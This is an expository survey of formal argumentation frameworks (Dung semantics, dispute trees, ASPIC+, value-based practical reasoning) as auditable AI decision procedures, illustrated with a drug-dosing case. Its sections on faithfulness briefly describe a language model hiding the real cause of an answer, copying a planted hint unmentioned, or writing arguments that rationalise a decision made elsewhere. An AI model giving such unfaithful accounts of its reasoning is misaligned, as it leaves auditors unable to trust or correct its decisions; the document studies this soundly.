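# Formal argumentation frameworks as a basis for auditable AI decisions

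## What it means to inspect the reasons for a decision

Computational argumentation is a branch of symbolic artificial intelligence, in which programs work on explicit statements and rules. It represents a question as a set of arguments, records which of them conflict, and applies a fixed rule to decide which to accept. For most of the field's thirty-odd years, people had to write the arguments by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them on almost any subject, so researchers have begun to build systems in which a language model supplies the arguments and a fixed rule determines the decision. They hope an outsider could audit such a system by checking which reasons it used, testing them and reproducing the result.

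An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a record of which attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Some frameworks also record which arguments support which, and some give each argument a number for its strength. A semantics is a fixed rule that computes from the graph which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. The result depends only on the arrows and numbers, not on whether the arguments are true.

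Take a system that must decide whether to give a patient a drug. It has three arguments:

- Argument a: give the drug, since it treats the infection.
- Argument b: do not give the drug, since the patient's kidney reading is too low.
- Argument c: that reading came from another patient's sample.

Argument b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so under the usual rules c is accepted, b is rejected, and a is accepted because its only attacker has been rejected. The system therefore gives the drug. A doctor who reads this record can see at once that the decision depends on c, and can check c by calling the laboratory.

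### Four questions an auditor may ask

An auditor who asks to see the reasons for a decision may want to know what reasons the system gave, whether it actually used them, whether they were good reasons, and whether changing one of them would change the result. The answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others.

In the drug case, the record lists a, b and c as the reasons used. It is harder to establish whether those reasons actually led to the decision. Suppose a language model wrote the arguments and was already biased towards prescribing because most of the similar case notes in its training data ended in a prescription. It might then have produced c to counter b. The graph would look the same, and it would not show the bias that drove the decision.

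The actual reasons for a decision can also be bad ones. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal that took the applicant's age into account. Telling the applicant this may correctly explain the refusal, but it does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. To justify it, the lender would have to show how the decision follows from a legitimate policy, such as a rule that the loan must end before the applicant retires. *Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos) reports that earlier work on systems that decide by comparison with past cases had already separated transparency (how the system reached the answer) from justification (why the answer is a good one). In the drug case, the justification depends on whether the laboratory did mix up the samples and whether the kidney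 limit in b is medically sound, both of which are matters outside the graph.

The question about change has the most mechanical answer. If the auditor deletes c and runs the rule again, the rule now accepts b and rejects a, so the system withholds the drug. This test shows how the rule treats the arguments it is given, but not what the language model would have written if c had not been available. The model might have produced another objection to b.

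### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The standard terms for distinguishing real reasons from convincing ones, faithfulness and plausibility, come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper considers a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation of how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

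People cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness just by inspecting it. They would need to know how the model works, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that they would then not need the explanation. Better user performance with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better because the highlights reveal whether an answer is correct, even though they have nothing to do with how the system decides. Researchers must therefore rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that these tests make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so two tests can give conflicting results for the same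 explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

The main alternative to an argument graph as a record of reasons is the chain of thought, the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to work out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The steps it has written become part of the input for what it writes next, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares to a person thinking out loud. The comparison does not extend to a system that reaches its answers without a chain of thought, because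 a chain that someone has it write anyway plays no part in those answers.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance.* The steps must matter. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step did no work.
- *Causal dependence.* The answer must come from the steps. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem contains a false line stating that the three sides add up to 32 cm. A model could copy that figure into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the line.
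- *Completeness.* The chain must disclose every critical cause of the answer.
- *Soundness.* The reasoning must meet the proper standards, such as logical correctness or conformity with the law.

Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three requirements in this list, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues concede. For an auditor, soundness concerns whether the reasons were good, while the other three concern whether they were the ones the model actually used.

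Completeness is the most disputed of the four. Experiments with planted hints often find chains of thought that never mention the hint, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to calling every such chain unfaithful. A language model's computation is spread over a very large network, so a description of a few sentences must leave things out, though what it includes may still be true. Barez and colleagues accept part of this, since they do not ask a chain to report every internal step. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete is fair, but it is of limited help to an auditor. If the system in the drug case based its decision on the patient's age and the record omits age, the auditor will miss that reason under either label.

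An argument graph offers a narrower guarantee. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether factual claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, a scoring model gives each argument a score, and a rule called a semantics combines the scores into a strength for the claim. In the main experiments, the claim is judged true if its strength is at least two-thirds, false if it is at most one-third, and uncertain otherwise. The paper calls the resulting property procedural faithfulness, meaning that the verdict follows by computation from the arguments and scores shown. Anyone who applies the same thresholds to the same graph will get the same verdict, which a chain of thought can't guarantee.

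The guarantee applies only after the arguments and scores exist. The system does not require its arguments to rest on retrieved evidence, and its designers leave that to future work. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive program of the same family, gets each argument's starting strength (its base score) by asking the language model directly. If such a program gave argument c a base score of 0.9, a reader could check exactly how that score affected the decision, but not why it was 0.9 rather than 0.4.

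### The case for deciding by argument

Advocates of argumentation most emphasize contestability, the ability of a person to challenge a stated reason and have the decision recomputed. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) observe that ethical guidelines and some laws call for AI decisions to be open to challenge, but most AI systems offer no means of correction. They argue that a contestable system must explain itself, let challengers give their grounds, interact with them, and correct any problems the challenge exposes.

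A person can challenge a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the model as a whole. Leofante and colleagues give the example of a lender whose rules grant loans only for continuous employment and count any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal itself. If the applicant could see the rules, they could make a stronger complaint by objecting to the definition of continuous employment. Many current explanation methods list only the factors that weighed most in a decision. Such a list would include "career breaks" but not the rule that the applicant could challenge. Leofante and colleagues consider argumentation unusually well suited to supporting these challenges, because researchers have already used it to generate explanations, model dialogues and revise a body of knowledge when new information contradicts it.

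*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a design where a language model writes the candidate arguments and the attacks between them, and a separate program applies the semantics. Each argument links to the passage it came from, so that a reader can check whether the model invented it. When a person edits the graph, the program recomputes the status of every argument. In the paper's example, a system recommends a medication, a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may flip. The recommendation in the earlier drug case would also flip if a doctor added an argument that the laboratory had confirmed the label on the sample. That argument would defeat c, so b would stand again and the system would withhold the drug.

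The number of cases a correction affects depends on what the person edits. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) distinguishes local contestability, where the change affects one case, from global contestability, where it affects reasoning that many cases share. Correcting the mislabelled sample is a local change, while changing the kidney limit in b is global and carries more risk, because a mistaken edit would affect every future patient.

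The advocates also claim that the argument graph explains its output faithfully. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) compare the graph to a decision tree, a model made of explicit yes-or-no rules, and argue that both are faithful explanations because they produce the output they explain. But a decision tree's inputs are usually measured facts, such as a kidney reading, whereas the graph's inputs are sentences and scores that a neural network has written. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other therefore applies here. They recall that researchers once gave that label to attention, a component of neural networks that weights parts of the input, and that later work cast doubt on it.

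The papers by Leofante and colleagues and by Vasileiou and colleagues are position papers that argue for a programme and report no experiments of their own. They share an author, Francesca Toni of Imperial College London, who is also a co-author of the systems by Dejl and by Freedman, so the case for argumentation has less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that complete contestable systems still need considerable engineering work, and Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that existing prototypes operate in constrained settings.

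The opposing worry is that the arguments may only justify a decision already made elsewhere. A language model could reach an answer in its internal computation, then write and score arguments that lead the fixed rule to that answer, and every check of the rule would still pass.

### Three uses of argumentation

How much this worry matters depends on what the argument graph is for. In some systems, as in the drug example, argumentation is the decision procedure itself. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls explanations of this kind intrinsic. Mathematical proof can establish a good deal about these systems, because the semantics is a mathematical object whose properties hold for every graph of a given type. But it cannot establish how the arguments were produced. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model's arguments and scores reflect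 what drives its judgement, and whether the system decides as accurately as a model that answers directly.

Elsewhere researchers fit an argument graph to another model after the fact. Sometimes the fit is exact and can be proved. Čyras and colleagues describe a scheduling tool in which each argument stands for giving a particular job to a particular machine, and an inefficient schedule corresponds to a set of arguments that conflict with one another. With neural networks the fit is usually approximate, and a common test is fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation, run as a model itself, gives the same decision as the original. High fidelity is limited evidence of how the network reasons because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, it relies on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A graph of a, b and c could match a prescribing network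 on every test patient even if the network based its decisions on each patient's ward, provided the kidney patients were all in one ward. Experiments that alter the network's inputs one at a time would give stronger evidence.

Argumentation can also serve as a protocol for challenging a decision, without claiming to show how the system reached it. Dignum and colleagues treat the AI system as a black box and set up a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the institution. The representative may open with a bare assertion that the decision is right. If the person disputes it, the representative must give a reason, whose premises can be disputed in turn. Bare assertions are the weakest moves, and arguments based on the system's input data are generally the strongest, though they too fail if the data are wrong. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of sufficiently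 strong arguments, and the decision stands if the person affected does.

The drug case fits this pattern closely. A hospital's system recommends withholding the drug, the doctor asks why, the hospital cites the kidney reading, and the doctor answers that the sample belonged to someone else. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on whose sample it was, even if the system never used the kidney reading. Faithfulness therefore matters less for this use than for the others, though the real cause of the recommendation can stay hidden after a successful appeal and affect the next patient. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments with people and from systems in use, and it concerns whether those affected can find the errors, whether the institution has to act on them, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than deciding without the machine.

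## Formal results on graphs of attacking arguments

When argumentation is the decision procedure, one can prove mathematically what follows from a given graph. Most of this mathematics builds on a framework that Dung (1995) proposed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* as an account of how people argue. Dung starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and illustrates it with speakers from two countries at war. The first speaker blames the other country for blocking talks, because its government refuses recognition. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so both sides are equally to blame. The first then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify the first country's own refusal. If nobody answers this charge, the first speaker has won.

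### Dung's framework

Dung's frameworks contain only attacks, with no supports and no numerical strengths. The theory needs three definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another member or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it defends all its own members.

In the drug case, argument a is that the drug should be given, b is that the kidney reading is too low, and c is that the reading came from another patient's sample. Argument b attacks a, and c attacks b. The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks b. The set {a, c} is admissible, because c attacks b and nothing attacks c.

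A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is also preferred, and every framework has at least one preferred extension, but some frameworks have no stable extension. The simplest of these consists of a single argument that attacks itself.

For the grounded extension Dung uses a *characteristic function*, F. Given a set S, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite graph, a program can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

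- F(∅) = {c}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and c is the only one.
- F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The set has stopped growing.

The grounded extension is therefore {a, c}, and the system gives the drug. It is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that these semantics agree in this way on every framework without an infinite chain of attacks (for a finite graph, this means no cycles). An auditor who sees such a graph does not need to know which of these semantics the system used. The steps also show that c enters first, on its own, and that a enters only because c did.

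Now suppose a nurse adds argument d, that the barcode on the sample matches this patient. Arguments c and d cannot both be right, so each attacks the other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. The two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}, are both stable. In {a, c}, c counters the attack from d by attacking d. In {b, d}, the attack from d on c defends both d and b.

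The auditor can conclude from the empty grounded extension that the recorded evidence does not settle the question. A system that gives the drug only when its semantics accepts a will withhold it, even though b, the kidney argument, is as unsettled as a. A log that recorded only "a not accepted" would not distinguish this case from one in which b was accepted. Many systems therefore give each argument one of three labels: in, out (when an accepted argument attacks it) or undecided.

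One preferred extension contains a and c, and the other contains b and d, so the decision depends on whose sample it was. Researchers call an argument *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one extension and *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to all of them. Here all four arguments are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted. A program that computes one preferred extension and acts on it could therefore give the drug or withhold it, depending on the order of its search, and its record would contain a valid extension either way. The auditor needs to see all the extensions, or at least the rule by which the program picks one.

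Further evidence can break the tie. If someone adds an argument e, that a clerk reprinted the barcode label after the samples were mixed up, then e attacks d and nothing attacks e. Applying F repeatedly now gives {e}, then {c, e}, then {a, c, e}. The terrorism charge also breaks the tie in Dung's example of the two governments.

### Reading an explanation off the graph

An extension does not explain well why the system accepted a particular argument. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Good Explanations for Formal Argumentation*, call it a global explanation, which covers everything the model concludes, whereas lay users need a local explanation of a particular decision. If the patient's file also held undisputed arguments about diet, every preferred extension would include them, even though they are irrelevant to the drug. Fan and Toni similarly object in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*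 (2015) that existing semantics identify acceptable arguments without concretely justifying them. They propose related admissibility, a semantics that keeps only admissible sets whose members all help to defend the argument in question.

Fan and Toni compute these explanations using dispute trees, which set out the reasons as a debate between two imaginary players. The proponent starts by playing the argument in question at the root. The opponent responds to each of the proponent's arguments with every argument that attacks it, and the proponent gives one reply to each of the opponent's arguments. For the original drug case, the tree is a single line in which the proponent plays a, the opponent plays b, the proponent plays c, and the opponent has no answer. Once d is in the graph, the opponent can answer c with d, the proponent can only play c again, and the line never ends.

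If no argument appears on both sides of a dispute tree, the proponent's arguments form an admissible set, so the root belongs to some preferred extension. In a finite framework, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when it has a dispute tree in which every line ends with the proponent's move. The endless exchange of c and d thus shows why a is in a preferred extension but not in the grounded one.

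In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski define a formal dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. They prove that an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. A doctor could take the opponent's role and question the system one objection at a time, without reading the whole graph.

Conversations of this kind can also be much shorter than trees. Suppose an argument has two attackers and a single reply defeats both. That reply also has two attackers, which another single reply defeats, and the pattern continues for ten rounds. The graph contains 31 arguments, but the tree repeats the last reply 1,024 times. Caminada's survey *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* omits tree-based games from its detailed treatment because they allow such exponential growth.

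Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, instead select the arguments that matter most for accepting an argument a. They first limit the selection to relevant arguments, which have a path of attacks to a and do not attack themselves. If the path has an odd number of steps, the argument is a direct or indirect attacker of a, and if the number is even, it is a defender. A set of relevant arguments is *sufficient* for accepting a if it is conflict-free and defends both itself and a against every attacker. An argument is *necessary* for accepting a if no admissible set contains a without it. In the three-argument graph, c is both necessary and sufficient for accepting a.

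Sufficiency and necessity differ when an argument can be defended in more than one way. Leaving d and e aside, suppose two laboratory clerks each say that the sample was not this patient's but disagree about whose it was. One names the patient in bed 4 (argument c1), the other the patient in bed 7 (c2). The two arguments attack each other, and both attack b. Either is sufficient for accepting a, so neither is necessary. But if both clerks rely on the premise that someone loaded the rack in the wrong order that morning, that premise is necessary, and the auditor would do best to check the rack first. Borg and Bex define explanations over premises and rules because a premise can be necessary even when no single argument is.

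They call a relevant argument necessary for a rejection if deleting it would make the semantics accept the rejected argument. In the graph with the barcode, the grounded semantics does not accept a, and the necessary arguments are b and d. If the doctor can refute either one, the system will give the drug. Deleting c would not help, because b would still stand. From the necessary arguments, a person challenging the decision can see what to refute, and an auditor can see which changes would alter the result.

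These explanations leave out two things an auditor would want to know. An argument that nothing attacks has an empty list of defenders, so the explanation for c in the original case is blank, even though a factual error in c would do the most damage. Borg and Bex suggest that in such cases an application should tell the user there were no conflicts. That would be accurate, but the user still would not know whether anyone had looked for an objection.

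The explanation also omits whether a defender is disputed. Under preferred semantics, the explanation for accepting a is the same before and after the nurse adds d, because c can defend itself against d. A doctor who reads "a is accepted because c defends it" cannot tell that c is contested. An explanation meant for auditing should therefore also list each defender's attackers.

### The cost of computing an answer

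A record is reproducible only if an outsider can afford to repeat the computation. The grounded extension takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. The other semantics are harder. Dvořák and Dunne collected the standard results for the *Handbook of Formal Argumentation* in 2018:

| Semantics | Is the argument in at least one extension? | Is the argument in every extension? |
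|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial | polynomial |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A computer can quickly check a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem if given the right evidence, but no known method always finds that evidence quickly. The same is true of a "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem. Π₂ᵖ is a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most researchers believe it contains harder problems still. To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, one must produce an extension without it and show that no larger admissible set contains that extension. This second step is itself coNP-complete. Even deciding whether a graph has any stable extension is NP-complete.

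If a system accepts an argument credulously under preferred semantics, it can publish an admissible set containing the argument, and anyone can verify that set by going through its attacks, without repeating the search. Researchers know of no comparably short certificate for sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, so an auditor may have to run their own solver.

In practice solvers do much better than the worst case suggests. Since 2015 researchers have compared their programs at the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation. CoQuiAAS, which won the first competition, translates the question into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that searches for truth values that satisfy the formula. Mailly, who reimplemented this approach in Python as *pygarg*, reports that the competitions show that current methods can handle large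 frameworks, but does not give sizes. The competition's output format also includes, where possible, an extension as a witness to the answer, which a later check requires.

Most solvers in the 2021 and 2023 competitions may be unable to list all extensions, according to Mailly, because the competition did not require it. The list can also be very long. Ten unrelated pairs of mutually attacking arguments, for example, produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferred extensions. When a person must inspect a decision, the graph will usually become too large to read before it becomes too large to compute. Mailly compares *pygarg* with PyArg, a slower program designed for drawing graphs, and considers the slowness no great problem because people who want to look at a graph are unlikely to use one with dozens or hundreds of arguments.

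### Where the attacks come from

Dung's theory takes the arrows as given, and a decision can depend on a single arrow. In the graph with the barcode, c and d attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. If the author of the graph records only the attack from c on d, the grounded extension is {a, c} and the system gives the drug. If the author records only the attack from d on c, the grounded extension is {b, d} and the system withholds it. The auditor cannot tell from the graph alone which version is right. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) argues that the dispute trees in earlier work on explanation by dialogue have a related fault, because they ignore the internal structure of arguments.

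Structured argumentation derives the attacks from the contents of the arguments. In assumption-based argumentation, which Toni presents in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (2014), the designer writes down rules, marks some statements as assumptions, and names for each assumption a contrary, the statement that would defeat it. An argument is a deduction of a conclusion from assumptions by means of the rules. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption that the other uses. The drug case could take this form:

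- *Rules.* Give the drug if there is an infection and the drug is safe. The drug is unsafe if the reading is low and the sample is the patient's own. The sample is another patient's if the log shows a swap and the log is accurate.
- *Facts.* There is an infection, the reading is low, and the log shows a swap.
- *Assumptions.* The drug is safe (contrary: it is unsafe). The sample is the patient's own (contrary: it is another patient's). The log is accurate (contrary: it is wrong).

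The three rules yield arguments a, b and c, and the arrows between them follow without further judgement. Argument b attacks a because it concludes that the drug is unsafe, the contrary of an assumption in a. Argument c attacks b because it concludes that the sample is another patient's, the contrary of an assumption in b. Anyone who doubts an arrow can trace it to a line in the list. The tutorial also describes procedures that build the arguments during a dispute between a proponent and an opponent. Researchers have proved that these procedures are sound, meaning they establish only conclusions justified under the semantics, and that in a wide range of cases they are also complete, meaning they can find every such conclusion.

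The encoding also determines what people can contest, because attacks can only target assumptions. The kidney limit, as written above, is part of a rule, so no argument in the system can challenge it. To allow the challenge, a designer would have to add an assumption to the rule, such as "the standard limit applies to this patient". In the example by Leofante and colleagues, the loan applicant who objects to the definition of continuous employment would face the same obstacle if the lender had written its definition as a rule without assumptions.

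ASPIC+, the other widely used framework, allows more kinds of attack. It divides rules into *strict* ones, whose conclusions follow without exception, and *defeasible* ones, whose conclusions follow normally. It also separates premises that are beyond dispute from ordinary ones. As Borg and Bex set out the definitions, an argument can attack another in three ways, and argument b could suffer each of them:

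- *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. Argument c does this by denying that the reading is the patient's.
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A second test that showed normal kidney function would rebut the step from the low reading to impaired kidneys.
- *Undercutting* attacks the use of a defeasible rule without denying its premises or its conclusion. An example is the objection that the limit was meant for long courses of treatment, while this patient needs a single dose.

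An auditor can use the labels to decide whether to check the laboratory, the patient's other results, or the guideline. ASPIC+ often adds a ranking of rules or premises that determines which attacks succeed, and other models use values and goals for this purpose. Structured arguments also make it possible to distinguish accepting a conclusion from accepting a particular argument for it, which the graph alone does not. Borg and Bex give a case in which every preferred extension contains an argument for the same conclusion, but not the same argument. The conclusion is then sceptically accepted although none of the arguments for it is, so an auditor can rely on the outcome without being able to name the reason for it.

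### When accepted conclusions contradict each other

Deriving the attacks by rule does not guarantee sensible results. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud showed that several existing systems could accept conclusions that no reasonable person would hold together, and they proposed tests that any rule-based system should pass. These *rationality postulates* apply to the conclusions of the arguments in each extension:

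- *Direct consistency.* The conclusions do not include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure.* If a strict rule leads from some of the conclusions to a further statement, that statement is among the conclusions too.
- *Indirect consistency.* The conclusions remain consistent after one adds everything that follows from them by strict rules.

A dosing system can accept two conclusions that its strict rules make incompatible. Suppose one defeasible rule puts a patient with a particular infection on the standard regimen, and another puts a patient with a low kidney reading on the renal regimen. Strict rules define the standard regimen as more than 500 mg a day and the renal regimen as no more than 500 mg. Suppose also that one argument attacks another only when its final conclusion is the negation of the other's. For a patient with both conditions, the two arguments about dose attack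 each other, but nothing attacks the two arguments about regimens. The grounded extension therefore contains both regimens and neither dose. Caminada and Amgoud give an example of the same form, in which the system concludes that a man is both married and a bachelor.

The output satisfies direct consistency, since "standard regimen" and "renal regimen" are not literally negations of each other. It fails closure because the statements about the dose are missing. It also fails indirect consistency, because adding those statements produces a contradiction. An auditor who checked every step of the semantics would find no mistake, because the fault is an attack that the system should have generated but didn't.

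The usual repair is to add the reversed form of each strict rule. If the standard regimen means more than 500 mg, then a dose of 500 mg or less means the patient is not on the standard regimen. The argument for the renal regimen can now be extended to conclude "not the standard regimen", which rebuts the argument for the standard regimen. The argument for the standard regimen can be extended in the same way to rebut the renal one. The grounded extension then contains neither regimen, which is correct because the conflict is unresolved. Modgil and Prakken proved in 2013 that ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under conditions that include such reversed rules, consistent undisputed premises and a ranking that meets certain requirements.

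The proof covers only systems that build their attacks from rules of this kind, so it does not apply to designs like that of Vasileiou and colleagues, in which a language model writes the arguments in ordinary prose and determines which of them conflict. If the model did not mark the two regimens as mutually exclusive, the program would accept both, as the faulty rule-based system does.

### The choice of semantics

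Someone has to choose the semantics, and that choice can change the decision. In the example of the two clerks who disagree about whose sample it was, c1 and c2 attack each other and every other argument also has an attacker. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and a system that relies on it withholds the drug. The preferred extensions are {a, c1} and {a, c2}. Both contain a, so a system that uses sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics gives the drug. Both results are defensible. The clerks agree on the one point that matters, that the sample was not this patient's, but their contradiction is also a reason to doubt them both. An auditor can recompute either decision without learning why the hospital chose that rule.

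Some graphs have no stable extension. If the file also held three arguments about an unrelated matter, each attacking the next in a ring, the whole graph would have no stable extension, and a system using stable semantics could report nothing about the drug. Dung gives a comparable example about marriage, in which two people love each other and three others form a love triangle. No stable extension exists, but the only preferred extension correctly pairs the couple. Many researchers at the time took a missing stable extension as a sign of an error in the knowledge base. Dung replied that a correct description of the world will include such triangles because they really occur.

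Dung acknowledges that nobody can prove the theory correct and that only convincing examples can support it. Dung shows that several established methods for reasoning with incomplete information are special cases of the framework, as are solutions from game theory. But these examples do not single out one semantics. The classical solutions of cooperative games correspond to stable extensions, and Dung cites a ten-person game without any such solution as evidence that stable extensions are not always the right notion. The rationality postulates do not settle the choice either, since ASPIC+ satisfies them under grounded, preferred and stable semantics. Experiments are needed to test whether people's own judgements follow any of these rules.

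Defenders of argumentation can answer that the choice of semantics often makes no difference. Besides the result on graphs without cycles, Dung proved a weaker form of agreement for graphs without *controversial* arguments, meaning arguments that indirectly attack and indirectly defend the same argument. In such graphs every preferred extension is stable, and the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all preferred extensions share. The graph with the barcode has no controversial arguments, so nothing is settled under either grounded or sceptical preferred semantics. The graph with the clerks does have one, because c1 defends a by attacking b but also attacks c2, which defends a too. A program can test for cycles and controversial arguments and warn the auditor when the semantics might give different results.

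The grounded extension is also contained in every preferred and every stable extension. An argument accepted under the grounded semantics is therefore sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics, and under the stable semantics whenever a stable extension exists. An auditor can rely on such an acceptance without approving the choice of semantics. This guarantee covers only accepted arguments. When the grounded extension is empty, the hospital must still decide what to do, and withholding an antibiotic could harm an infected patient.

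Borg and Bex's explanations offer limited help here. The sets of arguments that are necessary or sufficient for acceptance do not depend on the semantics, so two hospitals with different rules would give the same reasons for accepting argument a, though they could still disagree about whether to accept it.

The objection does not settle how much unresolved doubt should count against an action, which is a question of policy. A hospital that gives a drug only when the argument for it is accepted under grounded semantics has decided that an unanswered objection is enough to stop treatment. That policy may suit a toxic drug but not an urgent one, and it has to be justified on medical grounds. The choice is at least explicit and easy to vary. In *pygarg* the semantics is a single parameter, so a reviewer can run the same graph under each semantics and refer the case to a doctor when the results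 differ. The same question arises in another form for graphs with numerical strengths, because there are several formulas for combining the numbers.

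## Formal models of reasoning about action, values and critical questions

Most of the arguments in the drug case so far have concerned facts, such as whose sample the laboratory tested. Two doctors who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the drug, because one wants the patient to recover quickly and the other doesn't want to risk the kidneys. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain this with the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. Beliefs about the present and the past have to fit the one world that exists, so complete information should settle a factual dispute, and letting preferences shape those beliefs is wishful thinking. But when people choose an action, they try to make the world fit what they want. Several futures are possible, and people with different values can rationally prefer different ones.

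Justifying an action also takes a different kind of inference. In a standard example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, knows that the 2.30 train arrives then, and concludes that he will catch the 2.30. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) point out that one can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to reach London, the journey may rule out something better, or it may have side effects that outweigh its purpose. A doctor can likewise agree that the patient's infection needs treatment and that the drug would treat it, and still prescribe something else.

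### The practical reasoning scheme and its questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated such reasoning as presumptive, meaning that the conclusion stands until someone raises a doubt that its proponent cannot answer. Walton's practical reasoning scheme is a template for these arguments. Agent *a* has goal G, action A is enough to achieve G, and therefore *a* ought to do A. Four critical questions come with it:

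- Are there other ways to achieve G?
- Is A possible?
- Does the agent have other goals to consider?
- Does A have other consequences to consider?

As Godden and Walton (2007) describe the standard account, an argument that fits a scheme shifts the burden of proof to the objector, and asking a critical question defeats the presumption in the argument's favor.

Atkinson and colleagues found the word "goal" in this scheme ambiguous. They imagine someone in Liverpool who wants to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving London for Australia. The traveller could justify taking the train by the need to be in London by 4.30, by the wish to see the friend, or by the demands of friendship. Each justification allows different alternatives to the train. If the point is to be in London, the traveller could drive; if it is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport; and if it is friendship,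 a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

Their refined scheme therefore separates the result of an action from the goal and the value behind it: in circumstances R, do action A, to reach circumstances S, which realise goal G and promote value V. In the drug case, R is the patient's bacterial infection, A is giving the drug now, S is the drug being in the patient's blood and killing the bacteria, G is clearing the infection, and V is fast recovery.

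With more parts, the scheme has more places to attack. Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen critical questions, and later work added one about the actions of other people. The table groups all seventeen by what they challenge:

| Challenge to | Critical questions | Example in the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they possible? | The infection is viral. |
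| The effects | Will the action have the stated result? Are the action and the result possible? Could others change the outcome? | The bacteria are resistant to this drug. |
| The goal | Does the result include the goal? Is the goal achievable? | The drug will suppress the infection without clearing it. |
| The value | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? | The patient will stay in bed just as long, because of a broken hip. |
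| The side effects | Does the action also demote this value or another one? Does it promote another? | The drug may damage the kidneys. |
| The choice over alternatives | Could another action bring the same result, goal or value? Does this action prevent one that would promote another value? | A different antibiotic would clear the infection too. |

An unfavourable answer becomes an argument that attacks the original one. In the first version of the drug case, argument b (the kidney reading is too low) came from a question about side effects, and argument c (the reading came from another patient's sample) challenged the facts behind b.

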